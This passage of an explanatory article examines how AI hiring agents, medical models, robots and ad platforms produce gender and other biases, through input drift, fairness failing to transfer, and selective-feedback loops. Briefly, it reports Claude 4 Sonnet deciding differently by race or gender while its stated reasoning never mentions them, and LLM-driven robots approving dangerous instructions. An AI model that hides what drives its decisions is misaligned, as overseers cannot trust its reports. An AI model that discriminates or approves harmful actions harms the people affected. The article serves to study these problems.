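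The researchers report two exceptions. When someone deliberately altered images to fool a network, the signal became stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. The other exception was the network that estimated age, which showed the usual drift when faces were blurred but predicted higher ages when speckled noise was added. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

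The speckled faces suggest a risk in hiring. A military service record might show gaps of several months between postings, which a model could mistake for career breaks. The record as a whole would be unfamiliar, but the gaps would trigger a rule the model already had. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur or how strong it will be. They also did not test whether it affects men and women differently.

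### When the gap shrinks and when it grows

Unfamiliar inputs do not always worsen gender bias, and can reduce it when they push the agent towards a constant guess. If the agent cannot interpret any of an army service record, including the name, it gives every such applicant the same average score. A man and a woman then tie, and choosing between them at random gives the man a 50 per cent chance instead of 57.

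Men and women can still be hired at different rates when a model gives every unfamiliar applicant the same average score. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, all equally skilled on average, and that 30 per cent of the women but only 10 per cent of the men have unfamiliar CVs. The firm hires the top tenth, so an average score is too low and everyone with an unfamiliar CV is rejected. That leaves 90 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women competing for the posts, and men get about 56 per cent of them even though the model has no gender term.

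The result is different again when the model has to guess gender. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program that translates a Turkish sentence about a surgeon into English may have to pick one without any evidence. If most people in its training text are men, the constant guess favours "he" for everybody, including nurses. If the program can still use the word "surgeon" or "nurse" but has no other helpful information, it guesses the usual gender for that occupation, which is the stereotype. If it must give a single answer, it also exaggerates the skew, as with the surgeons in the previous section.

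The outcome depends on what the model is predicting and which clues it can still read:

| The model predicts | It can still read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's score | Neither skill nor gender | The same score for everyone with an unfamiliar CV |
| A candidate's score | Gender but not skill | Gender decides every comparison |
| A person's gender | Occupation only | The stereotype for that occupation |
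| A person's gender | Nothing useful | The majority gender for everyone |

For hiring, it matters whether a model can still detect an applicant's gender when it can no longer judge their skill. This plausibly happens often, because a first name is short and common, whereas an unusual career takes many unusual words to describe. But Kang and colleagues measured how whole predictions drift, not how quickly each clue fades, so their results cannot show whether it does. A developer can avoid some of these outcomes by training the model to abstain on unfamiliar inputs, though abstaining has its own drawbacks.

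### Whether fairness carries over to a new setting

A firm might test its agent on its own applicants, find no gap between men and women, and then use it in a new country. The best evidence on whether the result would still hold comes from medicine, where researchers can test one hospital's model on another's patients.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) used 12,024 cases from an American service to train a model to recognise skin conditions. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other cases from the same service and 12.86 points on cases from Colombia.

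Their second model predicted whether patients would spend more than three days in intensive care. They trained it on patients in general and surgical units and tested it on patients in heart units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7 points. The gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, so checking only its size would have missed a change in which groups the model performed poorly for. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among those groups in the general units, but in the heart units they were among the groups it performed well for.

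Schrouff and colleagues also set out mathematical conditions under which a fairness measure is sure to carry over. Write X for the application, Y for whether the person is suitable and A for gender:

- The selection-rate gap stays the same if P(X | A) does, meaning that the men who apply have the same mix of applications as before, and so do the women.
- The gaps in equalized odds, which cover both suitable and unsuitable applicants, stay the same if P(X | Y, A) does. In other words, suitable women's applications must look as they did before, and likewise for unsuitable women and for both groups of men.

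The second condition allows the proportion of suitable people to change. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out what follows when that proportion is all that changes within each group. A group's selection rate is

selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

where π is the proportion of the group who are suitable, TPR is the true positive rate, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the chance that the agent selects an unsuitable applicant. Suppose TPR is 80 per cent and FPR is 20 per cent for both genders, and half of each group is suitable. The agent then selects 50 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women. If a training scheme raises the suitable share of women to 70 per cent, the agent selects 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 per cent of them. The selection-rate gap has gone from zero to 12 points, while the true-positive-rate gap is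 still zero.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds before this kind of change still satisfies it afterwards. They also prove that a classifier with equal selection rates before the change will have unequal ones afterwards, unless it is no better than chance or the proportions change in a particular ratio. They can restore equal selection rates without new outcome data, but only under the same assumption about P(X | Y, A).

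That assumption can fail when inputs are unfamiliar. If suitable women start applying with army records instead of ordinary CVs, their applications no longer look as they did in training. The proof then doesn't guarantee equalized odds either.

Tests on data from real hospitals suggest that the assumption often fails. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from other American hospitals, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness by gaps in error rates between groups, which would have stayed the same if only the disease rates had changed. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. In five of 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a characteristic such as age or sex, models that were fairer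 in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak.

In one of their examples, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford judged whether patients were free of disease. At Stanford, it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at nearly the same rate. In Boston, an unfamiliar setting, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points between them.

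Yang and colleagues also asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model to use in others. On average over 42 settings, choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. This fits the hiring example, in which a gender term is nearly harmless until the other evidence disappears. A model with little information about gender has less of it to use then. But sex is a cause of some diseases, such as breast cancer, and a model that diagnoses them should use it.

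Overall accuracy will not reveal the problem. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* tested models that predict deaths in hospital after transferring them between regions of the United States. Their overall performance barely changed, but the share of deaths they failed to predict still differed between majority and minority groups by a median of 4 percentage points. Such gaps can easily go unnoticed. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* reports that most studies of models combining several kinds of medical data give only overall performance, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that validation at several outside sites is still uncommon.

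### Ambiguous questions and realistic hiring details

A language model can receive almost any text, so nobody can test it in every setting where people will use it. Testers usually give it short standard questions instead. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is one of the best-known sets, and the Spanish and Catalan tests mentioned earlier are adaptations of it.

Each BBQ question comes in two versions. The ambiguous version leaves out the information needed to answer. For example, it might describe a man and a woman waiting outside an office, one of whom has come about the secretary's job, and then ask which one. The right answer is that there is no way to know. The other version adds a sentence that settles the answer. Together, they test whether a model relies on a stereotype when evidence is missing and whether it still does so when the evidence points to a different answer.

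An ambiguous BBQ question resembles the army records in the worked example, since the model can read gender but has nothing relevant to weigh against it. But BBQ questions are familiar. They are short, follow a recognisable pattern and have been public for years, so a model may learn to answer "can't tell" whenever that pattern appears. A good score on BBQ is evidence that a model handles plainly stated ambiguity well, but much weaker evidence about how it handles a long job application in which nobody has pointed out that information is missing.

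In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how well results from simple bias tests hold up in realistic settings. They gave language models real CVs from people in information technology, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked whether the firm should interview each person. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In the simple version of the test, the instructions worked, and the four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

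The researchers then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, the location, a description of its culture copied from its careers page and, in some tests, an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three.

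Part of the increase may come from the lower acceptance rate in the realistic setting. Mistral Small, one of the open models, accepted 87 per cent of candidates in the simple setting and 40 per cent in the realistic one. A small preference changes more decisions when more candidates are near the cut-off. If the model's underlying scores follow a bell curve, the same preference would have about 1.8 times as much effect at 40 per cent as at 87 per cent. That would widen a racial gap of 2 points to less than 4, but Karvonen and Marks found a gap of 11. The added details must have changed how the model weighed the candidates, or made it less responsive to the instruction against bias.

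The careers page the researchers had copied from Meta praised diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour some groups. To test whether this explained the direction of the bias, they removed every phrase praising diversity, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

The bias was also hard to predict and detect. When the models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, the gap caused by Meta's company description disappeared, but it came back when the researchers added an instruction to be highly selective. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 CVs when only signals of race or gender changed, yet its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In the example the researchers give, it treated the same military background as a sign of discipline in one candidate and as a reason for doubt in the other.

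Instructions had failed, so Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal signals instead. For each layer they found a direction u, a vector of length 1, along which the signals for men and women differed most clearly on average. They then moved every signal v to the midpoint b between the two averages:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The edit is close to the formula for removing gender from word embeddings, but it sets the gender component to a neutral value instead of zero. It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented cases. The edit had side effects in some models. Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on a general test of knowledge, and in the realistic setting it accepted 67 per cent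 of candidates instead of 54.

These experiments show that a model can pass a simple test and still be biased in a richer setting. They do not show that unfamiliar inputs strengthen stereotypes. The hiring bias favoured women, even for technical jobs that mostly go to men, so it did not follow the usual stereotype. The researchers also did not measure how unfamiliar the prompts were to the models, which had probably seen many careers pages in training.

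### Robots that have to pick someone

Unlike a model that answers questions, an agent that carries out commands may not have the option of responding "I don't know", in which case it has to act on whatever clues are available.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe an experiment that Andrew Hundt and others published in 2022, using an existing robot program built on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The researchers told the robot to pick out a "doctor", a "homemaker" or a "criminal" from pictures of people's faces. A face does not show what someone does for a living or whether they have committed a crime, so the sensible response was to pick nobody. The robot picked women as doctors significantly less often than it picked men. It also identified Black people as "human" less often than people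 of other races.

This is the clearest real counterpart to the 100 per cent example. The pictures contained evidence about gender but none about occupation, and the command required the robot to choose. It did so by applying associations from CLIP's training data, not by exploring.

The 2024 study tested robots that use language models to plan. In one common design, the robot has a fixed list of actions, such as "find an apple" or "go to the table". A language model estimates how likely each action is to help with the task, and the robot uses these estimates to choose its next action. A slight difference in how the model rates two people can therefore change whom the robot approaches or helps. The tests covered how close a robot should come to a person, what facial expression it should show, and whom it should assist at home or in a rescue.

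Azeem and colleagues report that every model failed their tests. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". The models also approved dangerous instructions, including taking away someone's mobility aid. The tests also covered gender, but the most striking examples concern ethnicity and disability, so the 2022 experiment is more direct evidence of gender stereotyping.

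A robot can also put women at greater risk without any stereotype about their abilities. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which the software robots use to detect people was more likely to miss women and children. A robot that fails to detect someone may not slow down or keep its distance, so an error rate that would mean unequal service in a chatbot becomes a risk of injury. Azeem and colleagues argue that a robot that fails such a safety test should stay out of use until its developers have found and fixed the cause.

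## How an agent's own decisions can hide its mistakes

A hiring agent that keeps learning from new results corrects some of its mistakes. If it hires someone who does badly, the poor rating lowers its scores for similar applicants. But if it rejects someone who would have done well, it never sees how that person would have performed, so nothing corrects the mistake. This problem is called selective feedback, though some researchers call it selective labels or partial feedback.

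*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) describes how selective feedback passes bias from one model to the next. If a bank's model overestimates the risk of lending to one group, the bank makes fewer loans to that group and so collects fewer repayment records about it. When the bank trains its next model on those records, the new model can repeat or enlarge the error.

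### Five women and a hundred men

Suppose that 80 per cent of the men who apply for a job would succeed in it, and 80 per cent of the women. The firm's records show 80 successes among 100 men and 2 among 5 women. The managers rated everyone fairly, and the firm was simply unlucky with a very small sample. The probability of two or fewer successes among five people who each have an 80 per cent chance is

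0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ ≈ 0.058

or about 6 per cent.

The agent starts from a uniform prior, meaning that before it sees any records it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes among n people, its estimate of the success rate is then (s + 1) / (n + 2):

- men: 81 / 102 ≈ 0.79
- women: 3 / 7 ≈ 0.43

If the agent always picks the higher estimate, it hires a man, and does so again next month. It would hire another woman only if its estimate for men fell below 0.43, which almost never happens when 80 per cent of them succeed. The estimate for women stays at 0.43 because only hiring a woman could change it.

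The firm would have trouble noticing the agent's mistakes. The agent predicts that about 79 per cent of the people it hires will succeed, and about 80 per cent do, so it looks almost perfectly accurate when judged by all the new results the firm has.

Now let the agent explore until it has hired 25 more women, 20 of whom succeed. The estimate for women rises to

(2 + 20 + 1) / (5 + 25 + 2) = 23 / 32 ≈ 0.72

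The agent expected about 11 successes from the 25 women and 20 from 25 men, so hiring the women looked like a loss, but in fact the firm lost nothing. The agent's estimated success rate for women is still lower than for men, at 0.72 against 0.79, because it includes the unlucky early results. If the agent stopped exploring at this point and knew only each applicant's gender, it would go back to hiring only men. With real applications, the smaller gap would still help, because a woman with a somewhat stronger application could make up a gap of 0.07 but probably not one of 0.36.

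The example does not even need bad luck. This table shows what happens after each possible result for the first five women, with the men's estimate at 0.79:

| Successes among five women | Probability | Estimate for women | An agent that only exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.86 | Hires women |
| 4 | 41% | 0.71 | Hires only men |
| 3 | 20% | 0.57 | Hires only men |
| 2 or fewer | 6% | 0.43 or less | Hires only men |

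The agent shuts women out about two-thirds of the time. It does so even when four of the five succeed, which matches the true rate, because the uniform prior pulls estimates from small samples towards one half. With a prior centred nearer 0.8, the agent would shut women out less often.

The first row also shows why selective feedback tends to correct overestimates and preserve underestimates. An agent that overrates women hires them, and their results bring its estimate down towards 0.8. An agent that underrates them doesn't hire them, so it gets no results that could correct its estimate. The group with fewer records is also more likely to start with a bad estimate.

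### Why more data of the same kind may not help

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, studied this problem mathematically, with lending as their main example. The bank gains 1 − c when a borrower repays a loan and loses c when the borrower does not. If c is 0.7, the bank should lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 70 per cent.

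The bank starts with a policy π₀ and learns only from the people to whom it lends. The mix of people in its data is therefore

share of a type in the data ∝ share of that type among applicants × π₀(accept | type)

A deterministic policy always makes the same decision about the same application, so the last term is either 1 or 0. Any type of person the bank rejects is missing from the data altogether, no matter how many loans it makes.

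The first result is that when a starting policy wrongly rejects some creditworthy people, a new rule can achieve the best possible score on the resulting records and still reject these people. This happens because the records contain no evidence for accepting them.

The second result concerns a bank that keeps retraining. Kilbertus and colleagues call an update non-exploring if the new policy accepts nobody whom the old one would have rejected. Suppose the starting policy is stricter than the best one, and the update in round t is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δₜ. Then after T rounds

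probability that the bank has not reached the best policy ≥ 1 − (δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_T)

If every δ is zero, the bank never gets there. Some learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. Such a method keeps a rule that is right about everyone the bank accepted, even if the rule is wrong about everyone the bank rejected.

A deterministic policy can still correct its mistakes if its model extrapolates correctly from the people it accepted to the people it rejected. In a simulation with American credit scores, which ran from 300 to 820, a new bank lent only to people above a starting cutoff, trained a model on 10,000 cases and then used the model to make decisions. Lenient cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal decisions, but cutoffs of 650 or more led to essentially useless ones, and extra data did not help. The useless policies also had almost no gap in selection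 rates between Black and white applicants, so an auditor who checked only that gap would have approved them.

The remedy is a policy that gives every type of applicant some chance of acceptance. Kilbertus and colleagues call this an exploring policy. The bank must then correct for how often it accepted each type by dividing each result by the probability of acceptance:

estimated value of a new policy = average of d × (y − c) / π₀(accept | applicant)

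The average is over the people the old policy accepted, and a constant factor scales it to all applicants. Here d is 1 if the new policy would accept the person and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not. If the old policy accepted one in ten people of some type, each accepted person counts ten times to make up for the nine it rejected. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a bank with data from an exploring policy can get as close as it likes to the best policy.

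The proof holds only if the bank knows its own acceptance probabilities, no hidden factor affects both its decisions and repayment, and the population stays the same while the bank learns. The bank may also need a lot of data, because when it rarely accepts a type of person, a few results with very large weights dominate the estimate.

An agent can explore without deciding every case at random. One version in the paper accepts everyone who scores above the threshold and accepts people below it with a probability that starts at one half and shrinks as their scores fall. A fixed schedule that accepts, for example, every hundredth person below the threshold would also work if it reaches every type of applicant.

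Kilbertus and colleagues compared exploring policies with deterministic ones in two invented settings and on real records. In the first setting, the chance of success rose steadily with a person's score. The exploring policies found the right threshold, while the deterministic ones settled on a wrong one and treated the two groups more unequally than the best policy would. In the second, people with good prospects fell into two separate ranges of scores, and the deterministic policies never found the lower range. The more profitable policy in that setting was also more unequal, so exploration does not always bring equal selection rates.

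The real records came from COMPAS, a tool that assesses the risk that offenders in Florida will commit another crime. The policy decided whom to release, and the result was whether police rearrested the person within two years. The deterministic policy did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring policies had the higher total, even after subtracting what they lost while exploring, and their release rates differed less between white people and others. This comparison concerns race, not gender. The researchers also had to treat the COMPAS records as the whole truth, although selective feedback probably affected those records too.

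### Police patrols that follow their own records

The remedy is to give everyone a chance and to weight the results. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows what can happen with the first step alone. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where to send officers. The officers then record the crimes they discover, and the software learns from those records too.

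Their model has one officer, two regions and an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each region. Each day:

1. The police draw a ball at random, send the officer to that ball's region and put the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

The share of each colour in the urn is the model's current estimate of where crime happens. If the two regions have the same crime rate, the urn settles at a random mixture whose distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour it starts with. When it starts with one of each, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, and the police never learn that the crime rates are the same.

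Now suppose the crime rate is 10 per cent in region A and 11 per cent in region B. If the urn contains n_A and n_B balls, the probability that the next added ball belongs to region A is

0.10 × n_A / (0.10 × n_A + 0.11 × n_B)

With equal numbers of balls, this is 47.6 per cent. Region B gains slightly more balls, so it gets more patrols, which find more crime there. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the share of patrols going to region B approaches 100 per cent, with probability 1. By their standard, which is to police each region in proportion to its crime, the correct share would be 52.4 per cent.

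The officer always has some chance of visiting region A, so the police never completely stop exploring. The model fails because it counts discovered crimes without adjusting for how often police visited each region.

The correction is to discard some of the records. If 90 per cent of patrols go to region A, the police drop 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there, and only 10 per cent of those they discover in region B. The rates at which they add balls become:

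- region A: 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.0090
- region B: 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.0099

These are in the ratio 10 to 11, the same as the crime rates. Dropping records this way has the same effect as the weights in the lending model.

Police also receive reports from residents, which do not depend on where officers patrol. If the model gives reports and discoveries equal weight, the formula in the paper puts region B's share in this example at about 53.6 per cent, only slightly above the correct 52.4. The error grows when the crime rates are further apart or when the model relies more on discoveries. A firm would have a similar safeguard if it could learn how the applicants it rejected performed elsewhere.

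Ensign and colleagues then used data from Oakland, California. They set the starting number of balls from police records and the true crime rates from separate estimates of drug use. They paired the region with the most recorded incidents with the region that had the second most. The first region should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but when the simulation used only discovered crimes, it ended up receiving all of them. The correction brought its share back to about the right level.

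They also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, over a year. Its recommendations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct proportions. When the researchers filtered the records before PredPol received them, its recommendations still fluctuated, but around the correct proportions. The filter left PredPol itself unchanged, so a police force could in principle apply one without access to the software's code.

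The model shows that a loop is possible even under generous assumptions. Officers discover crime at its true rate and residents report it at its true rate, yet patrols still move away from the correct proportions. The model does not measure how much of the pattern in real police data comes from such a loop. A district may have many recorded crimes because more crime happens there, residents report more of it, officers go there more often, or officers record incidents differently. Police records alone cannot separate these causes, which is why the Oakland simulation needed an outside estimate of drug use. Ensign and colleagues warn that real reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, which might make their correction fail.

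### Who sees a job advertisement

The evidence on selective feedback so far comes from proofs and simulations, but job advertising offers evidence from working systems, and it concerns gender directly. An employer tells a platform such as Facebook which users may see an advertisement. Whenever a page shown to one of those users has a free slot, the platform runs an auction among advertisers. The winner depends on the bids and on the platform's prediction of how relevant each advertisement is to that user.

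Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to test whether this process skews who sees them. They advertised eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each, and gave every advertisement the same target audience and bidding strategy. The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90 per cent male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was up to 85 per cent female.

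They also tested what caused the skew. In one experiment they made pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women 98 per cent transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When the advertisements targeted all American users, Facebook still delivered the "male" squares to an audience that was about 60 per cent men and the "female" squares to one that was about 45 per cent men. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images itself. In another experiment they swapped the pictures on two running advertisements, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. The gender skew reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

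For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women, even though women were more likely to click when they saw it (0.167 per cent, against 0.131 per cent for men). The gap in how often Facebook showed it to men and women had no clear relationship to women's education or employment in each country.

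Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation for why men saw the advertisement more often is that women are more expensive to advertise to. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents overall and were about five cents higher for women than for men. Women control a large share of household spending, so retailers compete for their attention. An advertiser who bids the same amount for everyone therefore loses more of the auctions for women. Lambrecht and Tucker also found that men saw the advertisement more often on Google's advertising network, Instagram and Twitter. They call their evidence on price suggestive because they could not observe the auctions.

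The two explanations are compatible. Ali and colleagues also found a price effect. When they raised the daily budget for an otherwise identical advertisement, men's share of the audience fell from over 55 per cent to under 45 per cent. But competition for women's attention should push every job advertisement towards men, so it cannot explain why the cashier advertisement went mostly to women, while relevance predictions can. Price also cannot explain why girls in Cecere, Jean and colleagues' (2019) *STEM and teens* received on average 24 fewer impressions (showings of an advertisement) than boys, since the price was the same for both.

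An employer has few ways to fix the imbalance. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, which would have let them spend more on reaching women. Facebook rejected the campaigns because American anti-discrimination law bars employers from aiming job advertisements at one gender.

### What the advertising studies say about the learning loop

The advertising researchers measured who saw each advertisement, who clicked, and how delivery changed when they altered a picture or a budget. They did not measure a learning loop, in which a skewed audience in one period produces skewed data that then skew the audience in the next.

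Such a loop is plausible. Ali and colleagues explain that platforms use records of past behaviour to show advertisements to users who seem likely to respond. If few women see advertisements for lumber jobs, the platform collects little evidence about which women would be interested. But some findings are evidence against a loop within a single campaign. In Ali and colleagues' tests, the skew was present before users had responded, so it must have come from something Facebook's software had learned or been given earlier. In Lambrecht and Tucker's Facebook campaign, women clicked more often, so learning from those clicks should have raised women's share of impressions. Instagram was the exception. Men there clicked more than twice as often as women and received 86 per cent of the impressions, so learning may have added to the effect of price.

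A platform could test for the loop directly by showing a small share of job advertisements at random and comparing the responses of users it normally passes over with its predictions for them. Outside researchers cannot run this test because they do not control who sees the advertisements.

### Two rulings and an EU rule on feedback loops

In 2025, equality bodies in two countries ruled on Meta's job advertisements without first determining what caused the gender skew in who saw them. The cases grew out of tests by the campaign group Global Witness in the Netherlands, France and four other countries. Facebook showed advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KVIA.

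In an opinion issued on 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta Platforms Ireland had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job advertisements to Dutch users (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). According to the petitioners' law firm, the tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute (Prakken d'Oliveira, *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in...*). The Institute held that Meta has a duty to monitor how far its advertising algorithm stereotypes people and to take measures to neutralise this.

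France's equality body reached a similar conclusion later that year. RAIBL's *French watchdog challenges meta's job ad algorithm* reports that the body found Facebook's delivery system discriminatory because it showed ads for some jobs disproportionately to men and others to women. Both rulings concern unequal delivery, and neither is evidence that Facebook's software reinforces its own mistakes.

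Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act regulates this feedback loop in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with suitable measures. High-risk uses include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so the hiring agent would qualify.

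The rule was due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, so employers and platforms do not yet have to meet it. Article 15 does not prescribe a method. A developer who checked only the people the system had selected would miss the error in the worked example, because the agent's predictions about its own hires were almost exactly right. To find the error, the developer would need results for some of the people the agent would have rejected.

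## How language-model agents form new stereotypes by exploring too little

In the example of the five women, the agent's mistake began with a small, unlucky set of records. A learner can also form a false belief about a group when it starts with no records and has plenty of applicants from every group. Psychologists worked this out for people, using a learning rule that explores, before anyone tested it on language models.

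### Thompson sampling with four equal groups

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) imagined someone who needs a favour in each of 40 rounds and can ask a member of one of four groups. In every group, 90 per cent of people will help. The person asking doesn't know this and sees only whether the person they asked helped.

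The researchers simulated an agent that plays this game by Thompson sampling, a method for bandit problems that dates from 1933. For each group, the agent keeps a beta distribution, written beta(a, b), which describes how plausible it finds each success rate from 0 to 1. Both numbers start at 1, which is the uniform prior of the previous section, and the estimated success rate is a / (a + b). In each round, the agent:

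1. draws one random value from each group's distribution;
2. chooses the group whose value is highest;
3. observes whether that person helped;
4. adds 1 to that group's a if they did, or to its b if they did not.

The agent picks each group with a probability equal to the chance that the group is the best one, given the evidence so far, so it explores most when it has the least evidence.

In the first round each group has a 25 per cent chance. Suppose the agent happens to pick the red group and keeps succeeding with it, while the other three remain untried. After s successes in a row, the chance that it picks red again is (s + 1) / (s + 4):

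| Successes in a row with red | Estimated rate for red | Chance of picking red next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 79% |

Runs of success like these are common because 90 per cent of people help. The agent has not tried the other groups, so its estimate for each stays at 0.50. If the person from the red group had failed in the first round, the group's estimate would have dropped to 0.33 and its chance of selection in the next round to 10 per cent, so one person's chance failure can put a whole group at a disadvantage.

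In 50 simulations by Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, the typical agent dealt mostly with one of four groups and rated it above the others. Chance determined which group. When the agent chose at random instead, it dealt with all four about equally and estimated the groups' success rates more accurately.

Researchers usually judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. If every group succeeds 90 per cent of the time, every sequence of choices has an expected regret of zero, so the Thompson-sampling agent made no mistakes by this measure. Learning that the groups were equal would not have increased its reward. In another condition, where the groups' success rates were 10, 30, 50 and 90 per cent, the agent found the best group and estimated most of the rates well.

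The researchers also tested an agent whose prior favoured one group, with beta(10, 1) for that group and beta(1, 1) for the rest. It settled on the favoured group faster. The same arithmetic as in the table gives that group a 77 per cent chance of selection in the first round. The prior puts the group's success rate at 10/11, or 0.91, which is almost exactly right. But the estimates for the other three groups are too low, and the agent rarely collects the evidence that would raise them.

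### The same game with people

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths turned the simulation into an online game, set in the fictional Toma City, to see whether people would behave the same way. In each round, players picked a helper for a small business from four made-up groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each success earned a point worth one cent.

The first experiment had 399 participants in eight conditions. In the most relevant condition, all four groups succeeded 90 per cent of the time and participants had no prior information about them. People who chose their own helpers picked their favourite group about 22 times and their least favourite about five. At the end, they estimated that the groups would succeed 86, 67, 57 and 42 times out of 100. People who were assigned helpers at random estimated 93, 88, 83 and 76. The researchers ranked the groups for each participant before averaging, which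 inevitably produces some spread in both sets of estimates, so the evidence is how much wider the spread was among people who chose their own helpers.

Some players read flattering information about one group before the game, for example that Rekus are wealthy and generous. These players ended up seeing even larger differences between the groups, which were in fact identical.

A second experiment, with 2,005 participants, repeated the comparison and tested whether the bias occurs because people trust their impressions more when they feel in control of their choices. Some participants only watched the exact choices and results of someone who had chosen. They differentiated between the groups slightly more than the choosers did, so the lopsided sample was enough to produce the bias. The bias was a little smaller when other participants saw the same choices with the results in a shuffled order.

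The two experiments had 2,404 participants in total. The effect on people's estimates was 1.14 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second. The second figure is more reliable because it comes from a larger sample, so the bias in people's beliefs is probably moderate. Their choices were almost as lopsided in the second experiment as in the first.

### From one favour to twenty jobs

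Stereotypes are usually more complex than a belief that one group is better than another. For example, someone might believe that women are kind but unsuited to leadership. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) showed how the same process can produce such beliefs when a manager fills different kinds of jobs.

Each job now has two features: the competence people associate with it and the warmth, or trustworthiness. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers high on competence only, childcare aides high on warmth only, and garbage collectors low on both. The simulated manager still uses Thompson sampling, but it now learns how each group's success depends on the job's features, which makes this a contextual bandit problem.

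The features let one result affect many later decisions. Suppose the manager hires a member of the blue group as a garbage collector, who succeeds. It then hires another blue applicant as a doctor, who happens to be among the 10 per cent who fail. Next it needs a veterinarian. It has never hired one, but the job resembles a doctor's, so it tries a yellow applicant, who succeeds. After three hires, the manager is inclined to give blue people low-status jobs and yellow people high-status ones, although all the groups are equally good at every job.

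In simulations, these managers sorted the groups into different kinds of jobs far more than managers who chose at random. The researchers then had 1,310 people play a version with 20 real occupations, and the players' choices and beliefs separated the groups along both dimensions. Lowering the cost of exploring in further experiments reduced the bias, which supports the idea that the cost caused it.

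### Language models as hiring consultants

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the hiring game to language models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. In the prompt, the model is a hiring consultant in Toma City with 40 posts to fill. Each post has one applicant from each of the four groups, and the model gets no other information about them. It chooses one applicant and is then shown whether the hire earned a point. Every hire has a 90 per cent chance of success, whatever the group or job.

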